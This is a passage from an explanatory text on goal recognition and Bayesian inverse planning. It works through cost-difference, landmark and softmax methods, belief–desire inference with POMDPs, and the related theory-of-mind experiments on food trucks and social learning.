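E-Martín and colleagues estimated the costs without producing any plans. Their program estimates the cost of achieving each condition and works out whether achieving two conditions together costs less or more than achieving them separately. In Block Words this took between 1 and 1.5 seconds, compared with 8 to 12 minutes for the optimal planner on the same problems. The program's accuracy was 100 percent when the whole plan was visible, but 13 percent when only 10 percent of it was. The optimal planner still had an accuracy of 100 percent with 10 percent of the plan visible, but with more than 11 goals tied for first place.

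Another way to reduce computation is to count the things an actor can't avoid doing. A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, having boiling water is a landmark for making tea. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes a program that tests a fact by removing every action that could bring it about, then checking whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified problem where actions never undo anything. If the goal is unreachable, the fact is a landmark. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the program looks only for those it can find quickly, and it has to do this only once per problem.

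The program then counts how many of each goal's landmarks the actor has achieved. A landmark counts as achieved if it was true at the start, if an observed action requires it or makes it true, or if it must come before another achieved landmark. This last rule makes up for actions the observer missed.

In one example, the possible goals are to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the actor lifts block E off block A and puts it on D. The actor has now achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, or 60, 50 and 45 percent. The program returns the goal with the highest percentage and any others within a margin the user chooses. With a margin of ten percentage points, it would return RED and BED. A second version gives extra weight to landmarks that few other goals share.

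Pereira and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of earlier methods, and often better, in much less time. The method also handles stray observations well, because it counts only things that a goal makes necessary. However, its percentages aren't probabilities, it doesn't use priors, and it needs goals with distinctive landmarks. In an open field with many routes to each destination, no spot along the way is a landmark, so the count can't separate the goals until the actor has almost arrived.

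### Simpler formulas for finding routes

Masters and Sardina simplified the 2010 calculation for working out where someone is going. They replaced the lowest-cost path that doesn't comply with the observations with the lowest-cost path of any kind. They proved that this leaves Δ unchanged unless every lowest-cost path complies with the observations. If at least one doesn't, it is also a lowest-cost path among those that don't comply, so the two costs are the same. The program can calculate the lowest-cost path to each goal once and reuse it after every observation.

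The three-stage model of Zhang and colleagues relies on the same kind of comparison. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses the costs of two optimal plans to score each goal from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the observations add no cost.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, showed that the proof also holds for planning in general, where they expect exceptions to be even rarer. For instance, a cook who fills a pan and then opens a packet of pasta could have done these in the opposite order at the same cost. So one of the lowest-cost plans doesn't contain the observed sequence, even though both actions are necessary. On maps of connected rooms, the 2010 formula took about a minute or more per problem and often exceeded a three-minute limit. The simpler formula took between 3 and 7 seconds and always gave the same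 probabilities.

Exceptions are common on railways. A passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road in London and is still on it at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street are further along, in that order, and staying on the train is the quickest way to each. The simpler formula ranks them equally. The 2010 formula puts King's Cross first, because going the other way round the circle would add most to that journey. Masters and Sardina question whether this ranking is valid, but the difference has little practical effect. Even if going the other way added only ten stops for King's Cross and four for Liverpool Street, the likelihoods with β = 1 per stop would be above 0.99 and about 0.98 respectively.

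With Masters and Sardina's second simplification, the observer needs only the person's starting point and current position, and can ignore the route between them. A path through the observed points consists of the route so far and the route from the current position to the goal, and the route so far costs the same whatever the goal is. The observer can therefore rank the goals by the cost of reaching each one from the current position minus the cost of reaching it from the start. Airport security staff could work out in advance where in the terminal a certain gate becomes the most probable destination, and watch only those places. But because the ranking ignores the route taken, it is the same for someone who has just walked past gate 5 as for someone who started at the same place and reached the same spot without going near that gate.

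The shortcut preserves the ranking of the goals but changes their probabilities. If the first six steps in the grid example cost about 7, leaving them out changes Δ from 3.17 to −3.83 for A and from 0.83 to −6.17 for C. The likelihoods become 0.98 and 0.998, so the posterior probability of C, with A as the only alternative, drops from 88 percent to just over 50. The breakfast robot, which has to know whether the probability of coffee is above 60 percent, could not use probabilities computed this way. The shortcut also fails in most kitchens, because seeing one action doesn't reveal everything else that has happened.

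### When the test plans come from one planner

To create test problems, researchers usually run a planner once for each goal and treat the resulting plan as the actor's behaviour. Most later studies reuse Ramírez and Geffner's problems or similar ones. Researchers now also give language models problems of this form, as in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026). But a goal can have many equally good plans, and a planner may consistently produce one kind. A recogniser could then score well on that kind and badly on the others.

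Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, tested this by generating five plans for each goal and running the landmark method on each plan. In one blocks problem with half the actions hidden, the method identified the right goal from only one of the five plans.

They define accuracy differently from Ramírez and Geffner, as the share of candidate goals that the recogniser correctly labels as true or false. This tends to produce high scores. With 20 candidates, one of them true, a recogniser that names a single wrong goal still labels 18 correctly and scores 90 percent. A more demanding measure is the *positive predictive value*, the share of the goals the recogniser names that are true. The table gives this value as a percentage, where the recogniser gets credit for a goal only if it succeeds on a minimum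 number of the five plans.

| Share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one plan | 57 | 78 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| At least three plans | 31 | 61 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| All five plans | 13 | 35 | 54 | 77 | 93 |

When the observer sees everything, it hardly matters which plan the actor follows. When the observer sees little, it matters a great deal.

There is less evidence that the older benchmarks exaggerated how well the method works. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that its accuracy on the old problems was 85 percent with a tenth of the actions visible and 95 percent with half visible. On the new problems, accuracy with a tenth visible ranges from 89 percent, if success on one plan is enough, to 76 percent, if the method has to succeed on all five. With half visible, it ranges from 98 to 91 percent. The old scores fall within these ranges, and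 any recogniser that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse if it has to be right on all five plans. E-Martín and colleagues also took observations from a different planner, and their results did not change.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested only one recogniser. Their five plans also came from a planner that searches for the lowest-cost plans, so these plans probably vary less than the behaviour of five people with the same goal.

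## Computing goal probabilities from noisily rational choices

The cost-difference method compares two whole plans for each goal. Bayesian inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues developed it, evaluates the actor's choices one at a time. At each step, the observer identifies the actor's options, works out the cost of each option for each goal, and uses those costs to calculate how probable her choice was given each goal.

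### A maze as a Markov decision process

The mazes in their study were grids 17 squares wide and 9 high. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, rose from the bottom edge. Goal A was in the upper corner beyond the wall, goal B was in the lower corner, and goal C changed position from maze to maze.

To treat such a maze as a Markov decision process, the observer specifies its states, actions, costs and transition probabilities. The states are the squares the actor can stand on. The actions are standing still and moving to any of the eight neighbouring squares that isn't blocked by a wall. Each action has a cost and a probability of leading to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the actor got there. If the floor is slippery, so that a step succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the actor where she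 was, advancing one square takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, which raises the expected cost of the move.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching goal g from state s. The expected cost of taking action a first, and the best route after that, is

Q(s, a) = cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. V(s) is the smallest of these Q values. Each quantity depends on the other, so a program finds them by repetition, a method called value iteration. It starts with a zero on every square. It then replaces each number, except the goal's, with the cost of the cheapest move plus the number on the square that move leads to. In a corridor of four squares with the goal at the right-hand end, the numbers go from 0, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 0, then to 2, 2, 1, 0, then to 3, 2, 1, 0, and then stop changing. The program does this separately for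 each candidate goal.

### From costs to probabilities

A perfectly rational actor would always take the action with the lowest Q. A noisily rational actor usually does. The standard formula, called the softmax or Boltzmann rule, is

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β × Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state, and β is the rationality parameter.

Suppose the actor has to get past the wall, either round its end or through the gap. We treat this as one choice to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives the total cost of the journey by each route, and the probabilities when β = 1 and the two goals have equal priors.

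| Goal | Cost going round | Cost through the gap | Probability of going round | Posterior if she goes round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

For goal A, the probability of going round is e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹), or 0.73. For goal B it is e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹² + e⁻⁹), or 0.05. Bayes' rule then gives A a posterior probability of 0.94.

Going round counts against B only because an actor heading for B could have saved 3 by using the gap. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference. If someone bricks up the gap, she has to go round whatever her goal is, so both likelihoods become 1 and the posterior returns to 50 percent for each goal. Going round still costs 10 for A and 12 for B, so an observer who compared only those costs would continue to favour A.

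To score a longer path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of its actions. Suppose the actor, now past the wall, can step up towards A or down towards B. A step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the cost because she has to undo it. She steps down, which has a probability of 0.12 if her goal is A and 0.88 if it is B. The likelihood of both actions together is 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.087 for A and 0.047 × 0.88 = 0.042 for B, so A still has a posterior probability of 68 percent. After a second step down, A's probability falls to 22 percent.

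These calculations assume that the actor will follow the best route after the current action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) gives the full version, in which the actor expects to keep making noisy choices. Suppose she is one square from her goal and can only step onto it or stand still, each at a cost of 1. If she will certainly step forward next time, standing still has a total cost of 2, and with β = 1 she steps forward now with a probability of 73 percent. If her later choices will be just as noisy, the average cost of reaching the goal from her square is 1.28. Standing still then has a total cost of 2.28, so the probability that she steps forward now rises to 78 percent.

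### What β measures

When β is zero, the actor is equally likely to take any action. As β grows, she takes the best action more often. The table shows how β affects her choice at the wall.

| β | Probability of going round if the goal is A | If the goal is B | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

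With a low β, evidence accumulates slowly because almost any action could be an accident. When β = 1, an actor who wants A is about 15 times as likely to go round as one who wants B. When β = 0.2, the actor is only about 1.6 times as likely to do so, and the observer needs to see seven such choices to become as confident as one choice would make them with β = 1. This caution helps if the actor is erratic. If an actor who wants B goes round by mistake, an observer who uses β = 3 will put the odds against B at about 7,700 to one. According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits direct paths very well but erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

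The value of β can't be interpreted without the units of cost, because the formula uses only the product of the two. Suppose each unit of cost in the maze is one step, which takes two seconds. If the observer measures cost in seconds instead, all four costs double, and β has to drop from 1 to 0.5 to give the same probabilities. An observer who left β at 1 would be assuming a much more careful actor. A value of β that works for steps in a maze therefore can't be reused for minutes in a kitchen. Because only the product matters, choices alone also cannot distinguish an actor who minds effort twice as much from one who is more consistent about avoiding it.

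The actor's error rate depends on the number of alternatives and their costs as well as on β. With β = 1, an actor who has one best action and one alternative costing 1 more chooses the best action 73 percent of the time. If she has eight such alternatives, she chooses it only 25 percent of the time. The rule also depends only on differences in cost, so it treats a choice between 10 and 11 the same as a choice between 1,000 and 1,001. The calculation assumes that people's mistakes follow this pattern, which may not be true.

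### Fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals

Under the prior used so far, the actor has only one fixed goal. An observer who sees her go round the wall and then step down towards B must conclude that one of those moves was a mistake.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, also considered an actor who switches to a different goal with a small probability, γ, at each step. Before using each new action, the observer adjusts the posterior to allow for a switch. Suppose γ = 0.1. After the actor goes round the wall, the posterior of A is 0.94, so the probability that she wants A at the next step is 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.85. When she steps down, the posterior of A falls to 0.44. The observer now thinks B is more probable after one downward step, whereas an observer who assumes a fixed goal needs two.

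The larger γ is, the less weight the observer gives to the actor's earlier actions. If the actor chooses her goal again at every step, her earlier actions are no evidence of her current goal, so the observer in effect uses only the direction of her last move.

The third prior allows the actor to have a subgoal, a square that she wants to visit before going on to her final goal. With unlimited subgoals, an observer could explain any path perfectly by supposing that she wanted to visit every square on it. Bayes' rule penalizes such explanations because there are so many possible subgoals that each has a very low prior probability.

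Suppose there are 100 squares, the observer knows the final goal, and the prior probability that the actor has a subgoal is 10 percent, split equally among the squares. Each square then has a prior of 0.1 percent, so "no subgoal" is favoured over any particular square by 900 to 1. Now the actor takes three steps out of her way to reach a certain square before continuing to the goal. If each step was a choice between two options that differed in cost by 2, and β = 1, each is about 7.4 times as probable if she wanted to visit the square as if she had no subgoal, and the three together are about 400 times as probable. "No subgoal" is still favoured by about 2 to 1. If she sets out from somewhere else the next day and again goes three steps out of her way to reach the same square, the odds become about 180 to 1 in favour of the subgoal. If she had gone only one step out of her way each time,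 the observer would have needed four journeys to favour the subgoal.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used this prior in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to simulate the infant experiments in which a circle jumps over an obstacle. Infants who had seen the circle make the same curved jump with nothing in its way later looked equally long at a curved path and a straight one. In the simulation, the inferred goal of a circle that jumped with no obstacle was to pass through a point on the curve, so the model gave the two later paths almost the same probability.

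An observer can choose between these priors by calculating how probable all the observed paths are under each one. Baker and colleagues did this in their experiments. In the first, where some actors went round a wall with a gap in it and then turned towards B, changing goals explained the paths best. The logarithm of the paths' probability was −641.9 with changing goals, −651.6 with subgoals and −773.6 with a fixed goal. In the third, where several actors kept passing through the same square, subgoals did best, at −236.5 compared with −294.3 for changing goals. The researchers designed these paths themselves, so the figures don't show which prior suits people's real journeys.

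### Looking back and looking ahead

The calculations above use *online* inference, in which the observer estimates the actor's current goal from what she has done so far. In *retrospective* inference, the observer estimates the actor's goal at an earlier moment from everything she did before and after it.

If the goal is fixed, the two questions differ only in how much evidence the observer has. After the actor has gone round the wall and taken one step down, the probability that the goal was A throughout the journey is 68 percent. If the goal can change, the probability of A can differ from moment to moment. When the actor went round the wall, the online probability of A was 94 percent. To revise this in hindsight, the observer calculates how likely the later step was under each earlier goal. With γ = 0.1, an actor who wanted A at the wall would step down next with a probability of 0.9 ×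 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.88, or 0.20. For an actor who wanted B, the probability is 0.80. Multiplying these by the likelihoods of going round, 0.73 for A and 0.047 for B, and normalizing gives A a probability of 79 percent at the wall. The observer concludes that the actor probably wanted A at the wall but was slightly more likely to want B than A by the next step.

For longer paths, a program makes one pass forwards through the actions and one backwards, then multiplies the results at each step. This avoids listing every possible sequence of goals, of which there are about 1.6 million for three goals and 13 steps.

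The observer predicts the next action by averaging over the goals, as in the kettle example. Just after the actor has gone round the wall, the probability that she will step up is 0.94 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.12, or about 83 percent. If her goal might change before she moves, the probability falls to 77 percent.

The choice of prior affects predictions of an actor's next moves more than inferences about her current goal. If an actor has twice gone out of her way to visit the same square and now starts from a new place, an observer who assumes a single fixed goal expects her to go straight to that goal. An observer who allows for subgoals expects her to visit the square again. One who attributed the earlier detours to changes of mind expects her to change her mind again but can't predict when.

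### Where the answers differ from cost difference

For a single choice between two options, the softmax likelihood is the same as Ramírez and Geffner's. Going round the wall costs 1 less than the alternative if the goal is A and 3 more if it is B, so their formula also gives 0.73 and 0.05. The two methods can give different answers after several choices.

In the earlier example, an actor who can't move diagonally walks straight up, with goal M directly ahead and goals L and R off to either side. With β = 1, the cost-difference formula gives M a probability of 47 percent after both the first step and the fifth, because leaving the straight line adds two steps at any point. With the softmax rule, each step up raises the probability of M. An actor heading for M has one best move out of four and makes it with a probability of 0.71. An actor heading for L has two equally good moves, up and left,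 and goes up with a probability of only 0.44, as does an actor heading for R, whose best moves are up and right. The probability of M is therefore 45 percent after one step and 85 percent after five.

Masters and Sardina's simplified cost difference leaves out even more. It equals the sum, over all steps of the path, of the chosen action's cost minus the cost of the best action available. In the example with M, L and R, this sum is zero for all three goals, so the simplified formula can't separate them. The softmax rule can, because its denominator includes every option the actor had at each square she passed through.

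Choosing step by step still gives different probabilities from choosing at random among whole routes. In Masters and Sardina's example with two shortest paths to L and 3,003 to R, the actor walks five squares straight up. An actor heading for R has two equally good moves at each of those squares. If β is very high, she goes up all five times with a probability of 1/32, or about 3 percent, compared with 8 percent for an actor who picks a whole path at random. With equal priors, the step-by-step model therefore raises the probability of L from 86 percent to 94 percent. The right model depends on whether people choose a route before they set out or decide at each step.

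Unlike cost difference, the softmax calculation needs an unbroken record of the actor's steps. Ramírez and Geffner (2011) removed this requirement in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, which is mainly about actors who can't see the whole state. They use the softmax rule to simulate many complete journeys to each goal, then count how many contain the observed actions in the right order. If 130 out of 1,000 journeys to a goal do, the likelihood for that goal is 0.13. This estimate becomes less reliable as the number of observed actions grows, because fewer simulated journeys contain them all.

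Which method takes less computing time also depends on the setting. Once a program has solved a maze for every goal, it needs only a few multiplications to process each new observation, whereas the original cost-difference method has to plan again. But value iteration in its basic form stores a number for every state. A 17-by-9 grid has at most 153 states, while a kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion. Baker and colleagues solved their mazes exactly for every candidate goal, but Baker writes that larger settings would need approximations, both in the planning and in the search through possible goals.

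## Inferring mistaken beliefs and goals together

In the maze calculations, the actor can see the whole maze, so the observer has to explain any odd move as a slip, an errand or a change of goal. People also act oddly because they lack information. Baker gives the example of Harold, who crosses a campus one Sunday to a library that turns out to be closed. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open on Sundays. Or he may need the book so badly that he tries even though he is almost sure the library is closed. If he arrives with a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and only want to use the night drop box.

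A strong belief can make up for a weak desire, and vice versa, because a rational actor multiplies the value of an outcome by the chance of getting it. Suppose the walk takes Harold 10 units of effort. If he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the library is open, he will go for any book worth more than about 11 units to him. If he thinks the chance is 10 percent, the book must be worth more than 100. An observer who sees him set off learns that the chance times the value is more than 10, but not how large either number is.

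Background knowledge helps to separate mistaken beliefs from goals. Most people know that libraries are closed at midnight on a Saturday, so someone who tries the door then is more likely to be desperate than someone who tries it at noon on a Tuesday. It also helps to know what the actor could see, and whether he searches or turns back.

### Milk on the counter

Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants either milk or juice. The juice is in the fridge, but her husband has left the milk on the counter. He gives milk a prior of 0.7 and juice a prior of 0.3. Whichever she wants, he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she believes the milk is in the fridge and an 80 percent chance that she knows it is on the counter. The probability that she opens the fridge is 0.1 if she wants milk and knows where it is, and 0.9 otherwise.

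She opens the fridge, then closes it without taking anything. The probability of closing it empty-handed is 0.9 if she wants milk, because there is none inside, and 0.05 if she wants juice.

| She wants | She thinks the milk is | Prior | After she opens the fridge | After she closes it empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | in the fridge | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Milk | on the counter | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
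| Juice | in the fridge | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Juice | on the counter | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

When she opens the fridge, the probability that she wants milk falls from 0.70 to 0.40. If the husband had ruled out false beliefs, he would have compared 0.7 × 0.1 for milk with 0.3 × 0.9 for juice, and the probability of milk would have fallen to 0.21.

After she closes the fridge, the most probable explanation is that she wants milk and had a false belief about where it was (0.64). The total probability that she wants milk is 0.92. An observer who ruled out false beliefs would also infer that she probably wants milk (0.82), but would have to treat opening the fridge as a slip, and would have no reason to think that she needs to be told where the milk is.

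If the bottle was in plain view as she walked to the fridge, the husband might lower the prior for the false belief from 0.2 to 0.02. After the same two actions, the probability that she wants milk and was mistaken would be only 0.13. The most probable explanation, at 0.71, would be that she wants milk, knew where it was and opened the fridge absent-mindedly or for some other reason.

### Planning with incomplete information

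To calculate such probabilities with a planner, the observer needs a model of how people act when they can't see everything, usually a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP has the same states, actions, costs and transition probabilities as an ordinary Markov decision process. It also has a set of percepts (things the actor might see or hear), the probability of each percept in each state, and a starting belief, which gives a probability for every possible state. After each percept, the actor multiplies the probability of every state by the probability of that percept in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one.

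Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with a man searching three drawers for item A, item B or both. He thinks the probability that A is in drawer 1 is 0.6 and that it is in drawer 2 is 0.4. When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item 20 percent of the time. If he looks in drawer 1 and sees nothing, drawer 1's weight falls to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 while drawer 2's stays at 0.4, so drawer 2 now has a probability of 77 percent. If he then sees nothing in drawer 2, its weight falls to 0.08, and drawer 1 is again more likely, at 60 percent.

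An observer who sees him open drawer 1, drawer 2 and then drawer 1 again can therefore explain his return without assuming he is confused. B has only a 10 percent chance of being in drawer 1, so someone looking for B would be less likely to start there. With priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both, the posteriors are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16.

In a POMDP, the actor plans over beliefs just as an actor in a maze plans over squares. The expected cost of an action is its own cost plus the average cost of continuing from the beliefs that the next percept might produce. The softmax rule turns these costs into probabilities as before. Looking somewhere can be worth the effort because it may save a longer trip, so the observer doesn't have to add "finding out" to the list of goals.

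Ramírez and Geffner's program estimates likelihoods by simulating complete searches, so it needs only some of the man's actions and no record of what he perceived. They tested it on simulated actors in the drawers problem, an office and a kitchen. Given 30 percent of the actions, the program assigned the true goal the highest probability in 77 percent of cases in the drawers problem, 100 percent in the office and 73 percent in the kitchen. With 70 percent of the actions, the figures were 93, 100 and 95 percent. The simulated actors chose their actions using cost estimates from the same planner the program used, so these results don't show how well the method would work on people.

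Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, used POMDPs to model how people interpret each other's behaviour. They call their approach *Bayesian theory of mind*, after the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. For a single action a, the rule is

P(s, v, b₀, b₁, d | a) ∝ P(s, b₀, d) × P(v | s) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(a | b₁, d)

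where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior probability of the situation s, the actor's starting belief b₀ and their desires d, meaning how much they value each possible outcome. The second is the probability that they see v in that situation, which depends on their line of sight. The third is the probability that they hold the belief b₁ after seeing v. The last is the softmax probability of the action, given that belief and those desires.

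The observer can reason along this chain in both directions. If the husband knows that his wife has just looked at the counter, he can infer that she knows where the milk is and predict that she won't search the fridge. If he didn't see where she looked but sees her search the fridge, he can infer that she probably didn't notice the bottle.

### The food-truck experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a hungry student walking across a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and one may be empty. When the student leaves his office, he can see the near spot but not the far one, which is behind a building.

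In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck in the near spot, goes round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot and returns to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had originally believed was in the far spot. They judged that he liked the Mexican truck best, although it never appeared, and had expected to find it behind the building. The model gives the same answer, because he wouldn't have passed the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better, and if he had hoped for the Lebanese truck, he would have stayed when he found it.

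Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios by varying the trucks, buildings, starting point and path. They analysed 73 of them, leaving out five in which no combination of beliefs and desires could explain the student's path. They also tested three simpler models. In one, the student knows where every truck is. In another, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third is a motion heuristic, which ignores mental states and predicts the ratings from the student's movements towards or away from each truck, using ten weights fitted to the participants' answers.

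The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The motion heuristic matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about beliefs as the model does. Walking behind the building is a good sign that the student expected to find something there, and the heuristic can learn that association. The heuristic did much worse on the desire ratings. The case for the full model is that it predicted both sets of ratings with one explanation.

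The 73 scenarios also provide less evidence about desires than 73 independent tests would, because they fall into seven types, depending on how many trucks were present and what the student did, and desire ratings hardly varied within each type. Within types, the model's predictions barely correlated with the desire ratings (0.07). The correlation for beliefs was 0.28, so the model captured some of the effect of small changes in the layout.

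Baker also tested a version of the model in which the student never updates his belief after looking. On the 54 scenarios that showed a complete path, its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. Baker suggests that beliefs are generally harder to infer because people often move directly toward what they want. For example, a woman who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

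In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out what an actor had seen. They knew that he preferred the Afghani food cart to the Burmese one, and both to the Colombian one. The carts stood to the north, west and east, but the participants couldn't see which was where. The Afghani and Burmese carts might also be closed. The participants saw 19 paths and rated the probability of all six arrangements after each.

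In one path, the actor looks north, walks far enough to see the west spot, then goes back and eats at the north one. Nearly all participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani in the west and the Colombian in the east. If the north cart had been Afghani and open, he would have stayed there. He didn't check the east spot, so he must have found the Afghani cart closed in the west and known that the Burmese cart was the best one left. In a longer path, he looks north, west and east before eating in the west. Three arrangements can explain this, depending on which carts are closed, and both the participants and the model were less certain.

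The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.63 for the version in which the actor already knows everything, 0.46 for the version with free walking, and 0.61 for the motion heuristic, even with 48 newly fitted weights. This is stronger evidence for the full model than the first experiment's belief ratings, because the heuristic no longer predicts the ratings about as well as the full model does. Nobody had asked the participants about the actor's mind, but they seem to have needed to reason about it to find the carts.

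### What the observer still cannot tell

The observer can't separate two explanations that make the observed actions equally probable, as with tea and the hot-water bottle after the kettle. In the milk example, a woman who wants juice acts the same way wherever she thinks the milk is, so the observer can't infer her belief from her actions. The same problem occurs when the student goes behind the building, finds an empty parking spot and returns to the Korean truck. He was hoping for food he liked more than Korean, but neither the model nor the participants could infer whether it was Lebanese or Mexican.

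An observer can often infer more by treating either the actor's beliefs or his goals as known. In the second food-cart experiment, participants knew the actor's preferences and could work out what he had seen. In the maze studies, the observer assumes the actor's beliefs are correct, and so can infer the wrong goal when one of them is false.

Watching the same person again helps only if the circumstances change. If Harold makes the same walk every Sunday, each walk shows only that the chance of opening times the book's value to him is more than 10 units. If he still sets out after reading a notice that gives the chance of opening as 50 percent, the book must be worth more than 20 units to him.

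Even with correct beliefs, many different reward functions can explain the same choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists deal with this. They also show that the softmax rule has a second interpretation, found in the economists' models, where people always choose the best option but their choices look random because they know things about their own circumstances that the observer doesn't. If these hidden influences follow a certain distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax rule. So when a choice looks like an error to the husband, there may be a good reason for it that he can't see. Actual planning errors are modeled separately.

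Ramírez and Geffner suggest that an observer who doesn't know the actor's starting belief could list several possibilities, give each a prior and infer the belief along with the goal. This works only if the actor's actual belief is on the list. They leave open what to do when the actor is wrong about how actions work, for example when a cook thinks the cold tap runs hot.

### When the observer lacks information too

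Suppose the husband doesn't know where the milk is either, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is in the fridge. His wife wants milk and walks to the fridge. If she knows where the milk is, and goes to the right place 90 percent of the time, he should raise the probability that it is in the fridge to 90 percent. If she is only guessing, he learns nothing from her choice and should stay at 50 percent. If he thinks it equally likely that she knows and that she is guessing, he should raise it to 70 percent. To learn about the world from her actions, he needs to estimate both what she wants and what she knows.

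In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested when people choose to learn this way. Participants played a treasure-hunt game in which coloured barriers blocked some of the chests. To pass a barrier, a player needed an amulet from a wizard of the same colour, but only one wizard of each colour had an amulet. A computer-controlled character knew which wizards had them, but the participant didn't. The character was after a chest too, which might or might not be the participant's. On each turn, the participant could move or, for a smaller penalty, watch the character take a step.

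On one map, participants watched for an average of 2.9 steps, by which time the character had turned towards one particular wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards, the average rose to 7.0 steps. On another map, the participant needed an amulet of a colour that the other character didn't need, and most people didn't watch at all. Across 54 versions of the maps, the number of steps people watched correlated at 0.83 with the predictions of a model that infers the character's goal and calculates whether watching is worth it.

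The model compares the points a participant would lose by searching alone with the average they would expect to lose by watching the other character first. Suppose searching alone would use 40 points. If the other character needs the same amulet, watching will use 4 points and reveal the right wizard, and the remaining journey will use 24. If it doesn't, watching will waste 6 points and the participant will still need 40 to search. If there is a 60 percent chance that it needs the same amulet, watching first uses 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 46 = 35.2 points on average, so the participant should watch. If the chance is only 20 percent, watching first uses 42.4 points on average, so the participant should start searching.

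In a follow-up, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments and analysed data from 298 people. The correlations between the model and the participants ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, although the researchers had fixed all the model's settings beforehand. In the fourth experiment, participants could watch either an expert, who knew where the amulet was, or a novice, who tried the nearest wizard first. The game didn't show whether a wizard had handed over an amulet, but participants could infer it from the novice's next move, because a novice who leaves a wizard and heads for the barrier must have the amulet.

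Participants preferred to watch the novice on a map with few wizards, where the novice was already close to one, and the expert on a map with many wizards, where one visit would rule out little. However, they were told in advance who the novice was, so they never had to infer from anyone's behaviour that the person was ignorant. They also watched more than the model predicted in all four experiments, perhaps out of curiosity or caution.

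### Helping someone who is mistaken

An assistant who infers only a person's next action may help with the wrong thing. If a husband sees his wife searching the fridge for milk that is on the counter, he would waste her time by clearing a shelf so that she can see further back. He should correct her belief by telling her where the milk is, or serve her goal by bringing it to her.

Some toddlers may already infer a person's mistaken beliefs and goals together. Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, describes an experiment in which an adult put a toy in one of two boxes. An assistant then moved the toy to the other box and locked both. When the adult tried to open the original box, the child could help. If the adult was out of the room during the move, 18-month-olds more often opened the box with the toy in it. If he watched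 the move, they more often went to the empty box he was trying to open, as if they thought he wanted it for some other reason. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, follow-up studies have at least partially replicated these results, but researchers disagree about whether the children track the adult's belief or understand only his goal.

Some false beliefs don't need correcting. In *MindHelper* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, the robot should say nothing about a person's mistaken belief until the mistake gets in the person's way. For example, when a man can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot should fetch it from the fridge.

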